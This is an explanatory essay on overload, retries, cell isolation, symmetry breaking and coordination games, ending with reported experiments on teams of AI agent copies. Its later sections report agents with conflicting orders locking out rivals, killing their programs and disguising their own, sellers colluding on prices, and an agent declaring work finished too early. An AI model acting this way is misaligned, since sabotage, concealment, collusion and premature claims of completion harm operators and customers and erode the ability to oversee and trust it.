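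Rejecting a request takes some work too. If it takes a fraction *r* of the work of answering one, an overloaded server with capacity *C* that receives *A* requests a second can answer

(*C* − *rA*)/(1 − *r*)

of them. With a capacity of 100 and an *r* of 0.2, the server answers 75 requests a second when it receives 200, and none at all when it receives 500.

Google therefore makes clients reject some of their own requests before sending them. Each client counts the requests it has tried to make in the past two minutes and the number that the server accepted. It then drops new requests with probability

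max(0, (*requests* − *K* × *accepts*)/(*requests* + 1))

Google usually sets *K* to 2, so a severely overloaded server rejects about one request for each one it accepts. Setting *K* to 1.1 reduces this to one rejection for every ten accepted requests, but clients then take longer to detect that the server has recovered. The method also works poorly for clients that send requests only occasionally.

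To limit the harm to users, Google labels each request with one of four levels of importance, and its servers reject the least important first. They can reject requests for search suggestions early, for instance. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker doubts that this is widely practical, because many systems have no clear order of priority, or have only one that the business would not accept.

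A short queue is the simplest form of load shedding. For servers with steady traffic, Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends a queue no longer than about half the number of requests the server can process at once, and Gmail often uses no queue at all. Servers whose traffic comes in bursts may need longer queues, or they will reject requests they could have answered moments later. A server can also take the newest request first, because whoever sent the oldest has probably given up, but anyone who hasn't will wait even longer.

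Overload protection seldom runs, and Google warns that code nobody uses often doesn't work. It suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to exercise that code. Complex load-shedding rules can also create feedback loops, so engineers need a quick way to turn them off.

### Keeping a failure in one place

The simplest protection against cascades is spare capacity. In one of Google's examples, a service has a peak load of 19,000 requests a second, and each cluster breaks down at 5,000. Four clusters could carry the peak, but Google recommends six so that the service can survive the loss of any two. The operator therefore pays for 50% more hardware than the peak load requires.

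Operators can also divide a fleet into cells, as DynamoDB's engineers are doing. If one of ten equal cells with separate customers fails, nine-tenths of the customers are unaffected, as long as no failover sends the failed cell's traffic to the others. But a busy cell can't use idle machines in other cells. If customers' demand varies independently, it swings proportionally more in small groups, so a fleet that needs 10% spare capacity as a whole needs about 32% (10% times the square root of ten) when split into ten cells. Cells don't help if engineers send the same faulty file to all of them at once. Brooker adds that a circuit breaker can undo their benefit by treating one failed cell as a failure of the whole service.

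A refinement called shuffle sharding assigns each customer a random subset of servers. Suppose each customer of a 100-server fleet uses five servers, and one customer's requests crash every server they reach. If the fleet is divided into fixed groups of five, 5% of customers lose service. With random subsets, any other customer has only about a one in 75 million chance of losing all five of its servers. About 23% of customers still lose at least one server, so their programs have to switch quickly to servers that work, and careless switching adds retries. A fault that many customers trigger at the same time can still reach most of the fleet.

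Amazon's new limit on removing machines that fail health checks has a drawback too, because it can keep broken machines in service. Suppose a fleet of 100 servers runs at 80% of its capacity and 30 servers fail their checks. If automation removes all 30, the other 70 have to run at 114%. With a limit of ten removals, the 90 servers left in service run at 89%, which prevents an outage if the checks were wrong. But if the 30 servers are broken, 20 of them stay in service, and about 22% of requests go to them and fail. Retrying those requests until they all succeed would raise the load on the 70 healthy servers to the same 114%.

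### Limiting the reach of a shared defect

The main remedy for a defect in every copy is staged release. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the changes the company completed in 2026 after its two global outages. Cloudflare already released software in stages, but it had sent some configuration changes to the whole network at once. A new system called Snapstone now releases most of them gradually, monitors the effects and automatically reverses any change that causes trouble.

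Cloudflare's servers now keep using the old file when they can't read a new one. If they have no old file, they either let traffic through without the feature or block it, depending on which Cloudflare considers less harmful. A bot filter may therefore use outdated information about attackers or not filter at all. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to one of these services, the Workers runtime, first reach nonpaying customers, who therefore bear most of the risk.

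Staging delays a release, which matters for a file that describes current attacks. It also tends to miss rare defects. Suppose a defect crashes a machine once in every 1,000 hours. A one-hour trial on 100 machines has about a 10% chance of exposing it, but after the full release, a fleet of 10,000 machines would average ten crashes an hour.

Running different software for the same job can protect against defects that staging misses. It is probably the most expensive of these remedies, because a company has to write, test and maintain at least two programs, and pay for enough spare capacity for one to take over from the other. A staged release provides a little of this diversity cheaply, since the old and new versions run side by side for a while. Cloudflare's servers also keep old configuration files, which serve a similar purpose.

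### Whether safeguards cause accidents

Many of these remedies add parts to systems whose parts already interfere with one another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning there is little slack to stop one failure from leading to the next. More warnings and safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

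Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* makes a similar case from medicine. After an accident, people usually try to block the actions that seemed to cause it. Cook thinks this achieves little, because the same combination of faults is very unlikely to recur, and the new measures make the system more complex and tightly coupled. New technology that removes frequent small failures may introduce rare large ones. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009) calls the treatise required reading for engineers who run large websites.

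The outages give this argument considerable support. All five mechanisms Surfing Complexity identified in the DynamoDB race were meant to improve reliability, and failover spread Microsoft's failure in 2026. Brooker notes that retries reduce the everyday error rate, so a team that watches only that rate may keep adding them while the system becomes more fragile. But outages are a biased sample, because nobody publishes a report when a retry or a failover works. Cook also says that defenses stop most failures before they become accidents.

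Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few catastrophes. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping responsibilities and close attention to small errors. Cook partly agrees. He thinks people keep systems safe by adapting from moment to moment, and that they need experience of failure to do it well. Cloudflare applied this idea on April 7, 2026, when more than 200 of its staff practiced using emergency access to its systems.

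One objection is that air traffic controllers have slack because they can keep planes far apart, while software fleets, like Perrow's tightly coupled systems, have little. Microsoft's email traffic collapsed across much of North America within minutes, so skilled people can probably shorten such failures more often than they can prevent them.

Perrow's argument also applies to some remedies much more than others. A circuit breaker or an automatic failover adds an automatic decision that can be wrong. Capping retries and shortening queues mostly removes interactions, and dividing the fleet into cells removes connections between machines. Where engineers have a choice, the outages are a reason to prefer remedies that remove interactions or connections.

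### Whether large outages have become rarer

It is hard to tell whether this work has made large outages rarer or shorter, because operators rarely publish complete records. Cloudflare says its changes would have prevented both of its global outages in late 2025. That is plausible because they address the causes directly, but Cook would expect the next failure to have different causes. On January 22, 2026, while it was still making these changes, Cloudflare had a different kind of incident, in which an error in an automated routing policy leaked routes from its Miami data center.

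Even a year without a global outage would be weak evidence that a remedy works. If an operator averages two global outages a year and they occur at random, about one year in seven will pass without any.

The longest outages do not appear to be getting shorter. Amazon's lasted nearly 7 hours in 2021 and 14.5 hours in 2025, and Microsoft's lasted almost 24 hours in 2026. But these cases are well known because they were severe, and they provide little information about the many incidents that engineers stopped early.

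## Why identical decision-makers need something to tell them apart

Jitter and shuffle sharding both use random numbers to make identical programs behave differently, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking. Copies of a deterministic program, which makes no random choices, do the same thing whenever they start in the same state and receive the same information. This helps when the copies need to agree, but they are certain to fail at any task that requires them to make different choices.

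### Electing a leader in a ring

The classic example is leader election, in which a group of processors has to pick exactly one of its members, for instance to hold the master copy of some data. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied identical, unnamed processors connected in a ring. According to Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, she showed that no single deterministic program can elect a leader in rings of every size.

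The argument is easiest to follow for four processors that work in step:

1. All four start in the same state, so each sends the same message to the next one.
2. Each therefore receives the same message.
3. Each does the same calculation with the same data, and all four end the round in the same state.
4. The next round begins as the first did, so they are still in the same state after any number of rounds.
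5. If one of them ever concludes that it is the leader, the other three conclude the same thing about themselves in the same round.

Faster processors or longer messages would not help identical processors elect a single leader. Angluin's argument uses a ring of four processors in which those on opposite sides are always in the same state, so the ring either ends up with two leaders or never finishes.

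The simplest way to break the symmetry between identical processors is to give each a different number and make the one with the highest number the leader. A lock like the one Amazon's DNS enactors used also breaks the symmetry, because something outside the copies lets only one of them hold the lock at a time.

Random numbers work too, but not within a guaranteed time. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that a method that always finished within, say, 100 rounds would have to finish even when every processor flipped the same sequence of heads and tails. The processors would then behave like identical deterministic ones, which can't elect a leader.

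Itai and Rodeh designed a randomized method for processors in a ring to choose a leader when they know how many of them there are. If *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and they count the candidates by passing messages around the ring. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only those remain for the next round, and if there are none, the same processors try again. The average number of rounds levels off at about 2.44 as the ring grows.

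### One slot and many copies

Suppose *n* copies of a program want one slot, such as the right to run a job that must run only once, and that if two or more try at the same moment, they all fail. Deterministic copies in the same situation never succeed, because either all of them try or none does. If each tries with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one tries is

*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

This is highest when *p* is 1/*n*, which gives (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1).

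| Copies | Exactly one tries | None tries | Two or more try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

For large fleets, the chance that an attempt succeeds levels off at about 37%, so the copies need about 2.7 attempts on average. Copies with assigned numbers succeed the first time if they all follow a rule such as "number 1 takes the slot". But if number 1 has crashed, the slot stays empty. Giving the slot to the lowest-numbered copy still running avoids this, but the copies then have to agree on which of them are running.

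The random method also depends on knowing the size of the fleet. If 1,000 copies each assume there are 100, about ten try on average, and the chance that exactly one tries is about one in 2,300. If 100 copies each assume there are 1,000, usually none tries, and the chance that exactly one does is about 9%.

The same arithmetic applies when copies spread out over servers. If *n* copies each choose one of *n* servers at random, the chance that a particular server gets no work is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is about 37% for large *n*. With 1,000 copies and 1,000 servers, about 368 servers are idle, another 368 have one copy each, and 264 have two or more. If each copy had its own assigned number, it could take the server with that number, and every server would get exactly one copy. Without numbers or randomness, the copies would all choose the same server.

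Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that copies drawing independently from the same probabilities can't do better than choosing evenly at random. With ten copies and ten tasks, the chance that all ten choose different tasks is at most about one in 2,800.

Random numbers are far more effective if the copies can share what they drew. If 1,000 copies each draw a 64-digit binary number, the chance that any two match is about one in 37 trillion, so the numbers can serve as identities. After one round of messages, the copies can rank themselves by number. The copy with the lowest number takes the first task, the next lowest takes the second, and so on.

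Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, built this ranking into software agents that all share one learned program. In a game where two agents score only by choosing different actions, these agents succeeded every time, while agents trained by deterministic methods succeeded about half the time, no better than chance. When the researchers replaced the ranking with ordinary random noise in a simulated battle, the agents never won, because the noise made them differ without assigning them roles.

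### A forecast that defeats itself

Often nobody can assign numbers, and the decision-makers can't exchange messages. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They know only how many came in past weeks.

If everyone uses the same forecast, it will be wrong. Suppose 100 people all expect a bar to draw the same number as last week, when 35 came. They expect room, so all 100 go. The next week they all expect 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that they all go again. Attendance averages 50, but the bar is always either packed or empty.

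Arthur then ran a simulation in which each person had a different handful of rules for forecasting attendance, such as using last week's figure, the average of the past four weeks or the figure from five weeks ago. Each person followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60 without anyone organizing it. When too many people used rules that predicted a crowd, few came, which made those rules less accurate.

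Once Arthur had assigned the rules, the simulation involved no further randomness. The different sets of rules were enough to make people choose differently. Arthur leaves open what would happen if everyone had the same set, but in his model they would all rate the rules identically and follow the same one, so again everyone would go or nobody would.

In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet showed that attendance settles around the bar's capacity even with "zero-intelligence" agents, which follow very simple automatic rules, as long as their rules vary.

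If each person independently went with a probability of 60%, average attendance would be 60, but the bar would be too crowded on slightly more than half of the evenings. With a probability of 50%, it would be too crowded on only about 3% of evenings, but would have ten more empty places on average. Independent random choices therefore work well when there is enough spare capacity.

### The minority game

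Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win in a round, and nobody wins if they all choose the same side.

Players know only which side won in the last *M* rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each of the 2^*M* possible histories. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight histories and 256 possible strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random, tracks how well each would have done, and uses the best one.

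Players with longer memories left fewer winning places unfilled, partly because they were less likely to share strategies. With a memory of two rounds, only 16 strategies exist. If 1,001 players have five each, about 280 hold any particular strategy, and many of them may switch to it at once. With a memory of ten rounds, two players almost never have the same strategy.

According to the article *Economics*, waste is high when there are few possible histories per player and lowest at about 0.4 histories per player. Near that ratio, the players do better than if they all chose at random. When histories far outnumber players, waste approaches the level of random choice. *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* adds that each player needs at least two strategies to switch between, because with only one the game falls into a simple repeating pattern.

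Coin flips are hard to beat by much, though. If 1,001 players flipped coins, about 488 would win in an average round, only 12 short of the maximum.

Challet and Zhang also tried replacing the worst player at intervals with a clone of the best one. When each clone had one new strategy, the group improved over time. With perfect clones, the population eventually held a single set of strategies, and the result was "tremendous waste". Clones created at different times had different scores for their strategies, but these differences did not separate them enough to prevent this waste.

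### How different AI copies already are

Two copies of a language model can answer the same question differently because each usually picks its next word at random, weighted by the probability it calculates for each possible word. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Copies also tend to receive different instructions and build up different histories. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) cites work in which identical agents developed distinct personalities and memories by interacting.

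Angluin's proof therefore doesn't apply to them directly. If 1,000 copies are each repairing a different customer's software, their instructions will normally lead them to different files without any coordination. Random choice is also enough when there are far more options than copies and a collision does little harm. If 100 copies each pick one of 10,000 servers uniformly at random, each copy has only about a 1% chance of sharing its server with another.

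Copies of a model rarely choose evenly between options. If the model gives one answer a 90% chance, two copies will both choose it 81% of the time. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports an extreme case in which Llama-3, asked to flip a coin 660 times at temperatures up to 1.0, answered heads every time.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 models in November 2025. They asked pairs of copies to name something, such as a city or a color, and rewarded them only if their answers differed. The copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. Two copies would also match 27% of the time if each chose at random from about four equally likely answers. Match rates ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B.

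Raising the temperature made the copies match less often, but even at the highest setting they matched more often than people did. Copies told to play 50 people with different ages, jobs and education also matched more often than people did. When each copy had to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, the match rate fell to 12%, so the copies had plenty of answers available that they were not otherwise using. Pairs of different models matched only 8% of the time.

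#### Small similarities in large fleets

A small tendency to choose alike matters more as a fleet grows. Suppose *N* copies choose between two equally likely sides, and *ρ* is the correlation between two copies' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The variance of the number on each side, a measure of how much it fluctuates, is then

1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*

times what it would be with coin flips.

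Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play the minority game, with one point for winning and minus one for losing. Each copy saw the last three results and its own recent choices. The correlation between the copies' choices was 0.16, and the variance was 2.59 times the coin-flip level, almost exactly what the formula gives. Each copy lost an average of 0.40 points a round, while 11 coin flippers would each lose about 0.25.

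With 1,001 copies and the same correlation, the variance would be 161 times the coin-flip level. The number on one side would typically differ from the average by about 200, compared with 16 for coin flippers. This is only an illustration, because the experiment was a small pilot with two runs of this kind, and the correlation might change in a larger group. But sampling randomness can't be relied on to average out when copies lean the same way in response to the same news.

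Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, also blame similar reasoning about a shared history for the poor results of groups of three or four agents in a version of the El Farol problem. Each agent had one of six personality prompts, such as cautious or contrarian. More agents went to the bar than it could hold in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 73% with larger ones. If each agent had chosen at random, with a probability of going equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, the bar would have been over capacity in 26% to 31% of rounds.

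That comparison probably overstates the effect of similarity, because the game's rewards gave agents reason to go more often than the benchmark assumes. With three agents and one place, going and staying away have the same expected reward when each agent goes half the time, and independent agents would overload the bar in 50% of rounds. The same calculation for four agents and two places gives 57%. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent, self-interested agents would. The larger models did worse, but the researchers did not fully control the comparison between model sizes.

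#### Labels and random numbers need a rule

Giving each copy a different input is not enough if the copies don't use it effectively. Chong and colleagues put a private random number in each agent's prompt. A copy could have chosen side A whenever its number was below one half, but the stronger model's choices matched that rule only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a group with six copies of that model, the correlation between the copies did fall, from 0.25 to 0.09, but only one run included the random numbers.

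Labels can fail in the same way. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect eight balls, with a ball counting only if exactly one copy chose it. At temperature zero, calling one copy the leader and the other the follower made no difference. The pair never finished, because the labels didn't specify which copy should take which ball. After each collision, both changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

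The researchers then told each copy to work out how to divide the whole job, using what both could see, and to take the part its label indicated. Across all their tests of this type, including some where the copies had to choose the same target, the success rate was 99.6%. Being alike helped the copies here, because they tended to arrive at the same division without exchanging messages.

A player number might serve the same purpose. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired copies of the same language model as Player 1 and Player 2. In games that required different choices, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the benchmark for players who can't coordinate. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in the simplest of these games, although their copies were also numbered this way.

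## What teams of AI copies have done so far

In the games in the previous section, copies of a model made one small choice at a time. In 2026, companies also gave teams of copies projects that would take people months or years. These copies are agents, models that run commands and edit files by themselves until a job is done.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In August 2026, dozens of copies of an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995 that relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. The copies had to write out every step in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

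According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success in their first attempts but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built around a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, helped build the platform.

Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones and add them to the tree. Other agents then ask the platform which unproved statements are ready for work. Each statement and its proof have their own files, so agents don't have to edit the same files. The platform checks each proof on the assumption that the smaller statements under it are true, so an agent can finish its part before anyone has proved them. On the last evening, an agent proved the final unproved statement, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds.

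This arrangement removes most of the waiting, but agents can waste a lot of work if they build on a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked a new statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how, on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

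Working separately also led to a lot of repetition. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

People wrote no mathematics for this run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. But people had designed the platform that the agents needed to succeed.

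Anthropic later repeated the proof without Prove2Me, using 1,000 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison below draws on Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | August run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
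| Division of work | Prove2Me's tree of statements | One lead, 999 helpers and a shared database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional comments on priorities | None |

The lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts to helpers. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database could handle 1,000 agents writing at once, and it broke the symmetry between the helpers much as a lock would.

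The repeat had an easier start, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. The researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. The repeat team wrote about three times as many tokens an hour as the August team, but if "dozens" meant 50 agents, each agent averaged only about 70,000, compared with 450,000 in August. Many helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for assignments or for Lean, although the newer model may also have needed fewer words.

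In an earlier version of the team, all the agents shared one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. The researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini describes a smaller team from early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

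The team had no lead, and its members could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the system that combined their work, made the second one choose another. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one.

The system of claims stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini found that having 16 agents no longer helped. Claiming tasks spreads agents out only if they can find different tasks to claim, and here they could all see only the same error.

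Carlini's remedy used GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in the smaller group of files. Each agent had a different group, so the agents could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

Suppose ten files each contain something that the new compiler gets wrong, and each of the 16 agents tests a random tenth of all the files. The chance that at least one agent finds a given bug is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so the team can work on about eight bugs at once instead of one, although some agents will still work on the same bug. The method missed bugs that appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

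Carlini used randomness in a similar way to save time on tests. Each agent could run a small random sample of the tests, which stayed the same for that agent but differed between agents. The team still covered everything, and each agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Amazon gives each machine its own fixed delay for scheduled jobs for much the same reason.

The agents' shared weights probably did not cause the trouble with the kernel. Sixteen different models, or 16 people who could not talk to one another, would probably have run into the same error. The agents needed a way to see different parts of the problem, and a person had to provide it.

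### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had agents build a web browser from scratch. It mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and sometimes assigned different models to different roles, so not all the agents were exact copies.

At first, all the agents had equal status. They recorded what they were doing in a shared file, and an agent had to obtain a lock before changing it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

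The size of the slowdown gives a rough idea of how much of their working time the agents held the lock. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *s* of its working time, the team can never do more work than 1/*s* agents who don't have to wait, and adding agents beyond that point only makes the queue longer. An output equal to that of two or three agents therefore suggests that each one held the lock for a third to a half of the time it was working.

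Some of this came from agents misusing the lock. They forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it, and more detailed instructions did not help. Cursor then tried a method without locks, in which an agent's change fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

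The design that worked has planners and workers. A planner divides its part of the project into tasks and can hand a large piece to another planner. A worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without knowing about the other workers, and reports back to the planner. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a run of this kind peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour and needed no human intervention for a week.

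The engineers had tried several other arrangements first. In one, a single agent had to plan, assign work, review it and combine the results, and it began to pause at random and declare the project finished too early. In another, an agent that checked every change before it was merged into the main code became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, who could resolve conflicts themselves.

When Cursor required the code to be completely correct before every saved change, one small mistake could halt the whole team. Many agents then rushed to fix it and interfered with one another, much like the thundering herds in earlier sections. The engineers found it better to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, which other agents would soon fix, and they recommend a separate clean-up before release.

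The other problem was the disk. Hundreds of agents were compiling the same large project at once, reading and writing many gigabytes a second. In a later run, the project consisted of many smaller parts that agents could compile separately. They spent far less time waiting, and the team's output was several times higher.

### When a team beats separate copies

Teams of AI copies can do much better than the same number of copies working alone. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents that had a shared folder and no assigned roles with agents that could not communicate. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of *k* agents solved about as many tasks as 4*k* separate agents, and the advantage grew with the size of the team.

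They also asked agents to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits. The best program from four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working separately was 3,160 bytes, while a team of four copies wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes. Agents on a team can use each other's discoveries to avoid dead ends, which separate agents can't do.

However, Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when they have little computing time or no clear way to measure progress. This fits the projects above, in which the agents could use Lean or a set of tests to check their work.

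Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours making a browser-based fantasy game for people to play. The games were all bad. They ran too fast for people and had incomprehensible controls. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Poor taste was at least part of the problem, since well-coordinated agents could still have made a bad game.

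A search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects went better. A team of 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws after writing 27 million tokens, while separate copies found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many per token, but the separate copies had been told to look only in the core of each project. Within the core, the two methods were about equally efficient.

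Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so it made sense to use both methods. The agents on the team started with identical instructions, but they built their own tools and learned to specialize in different kinds of flaw. Copies can therefore become usefully different during a long job, at least when there are far more things to find than agents looking for them.

### Failures that better models may outgrow

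Some failures in Anthropic's experiments were much less common with newer models. In the game project, agents proposed changes to be merged into the shared code. Teams of 80 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, but merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share merged also fell as the teams grew.

Teams of Opus 4.8 copies and teams of Mythos Preview copies merged most of their proposals, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. It was the most recent of the five, which suggests that this kind of teamwork depends on ability, though one model is weak evidence.

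Another experiment tested whether copies could combine what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models.

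Psychologists have found the same problem in groups of people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Sharing weights doesn't solve it, because what an agent learns during a task is not in its weights. The agent still has to tell the others, and they have to take the information seriously.

The most dramatic failures occurred when copies had conflicting orders. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

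Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability didn't always make agents more peaceful from the start.

Conflicting instructions were enough to make the three copies rivals, even though they had no known personal ambitions. This bears on the argument that AI copies would avoid much of the friction in human organizations because they have no careers to compete for. A real company could easily create the same situation if two departments gave their agents incompatible jobs.

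### Failures that come from being alike

Making the copies more capable may not help if the problem is that they all do the same thing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists this problem separately from unreliable agents and poor communication. It uses "monoculture collapse" to mean that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

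Anthropic found several examples of copies behaving alike. In an early version of the game project, 30 copies started at the same time, and each could create a branch, a separate line of work with its own name. Eighteen named theirs "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name.

In another experiment, agents that could talk to each other had to make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Communication evidently did not lead them to choose more varied projects. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

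The copies in these experiments probably behaved more alike than agents would in ordinary use, because they had the same instructions and often started at the same time. Anthropic still expects that when many real-world agents face the same situation, they will behave much more alike than people would.

Being alike can also help copies coordinate, though this doesn't always benefit anyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods, gave them all the same costs, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This is weak evidence that being alike helped, since sellers built on different models could have copied the listed prices just as easily.

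#### When copies check each other's work

Many teams rely on copies to review one another's work, but a reviewer can catch a mistake only if it doesn't share it. The Fermat project is somewhat encouraging because its agents caught several false statements, including at least two that another copy had reviewed and approved. The reviewers had the same weights but had looked at the problem in different ways.

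That record can't show how many errors every copy would miss. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors, and no copy can detect half of those. By the earlier formula for shared defects, two reviewers together would miss about 5.3% of errors, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

In the Fermat project, Lean limited the damage such blind spots could do. The agents could not have completed a Lean proof of a false statement, however many agents approved it, so a shared mistake would have wasted time but not made the final proof wrong. Most work has no comparable check. In the repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment, for instance, coding agents from several companies made the same mistake about circles, even though their programs had all passed 200 tests.

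#### A flood of requests

The closest parallel to a retry storm is an experiment in which Anthropic's agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote small programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second and quickly flooded the system. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This failure probably had more than one cause. Frequent requests are "selfish" in the same way as retries, so competing agents built on different models might have done the same. But if identical agents all arrive at this strategy at about the same time, there is little warning. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions, their motives and how inclined the model is to cooperate.

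Agents with a common goal have less reason to crowd each other out, but they may still all check the same thing at once. On the last night of the August run, five agents looked up the status of Fermat's Last Theorem within about 90 seconds, and one of them planned to check related entries every ten seconds. This was harmless in a team of dozens. If 1,000 agents each sent one request every ten seconds, they would make 100 requests a second, the full capacity of the server in the opening example.

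## Whether foresight would let AI copies avoid these failures

The AI agents that flooded a job system with 2.4 million requests could reason about one another, unlike the 1,000 clients in the opening example. But the agents were competing for places and had no agreed rules. Copies with a common goal and time to prepare might do much better.

### The case that copies would get in each other's way

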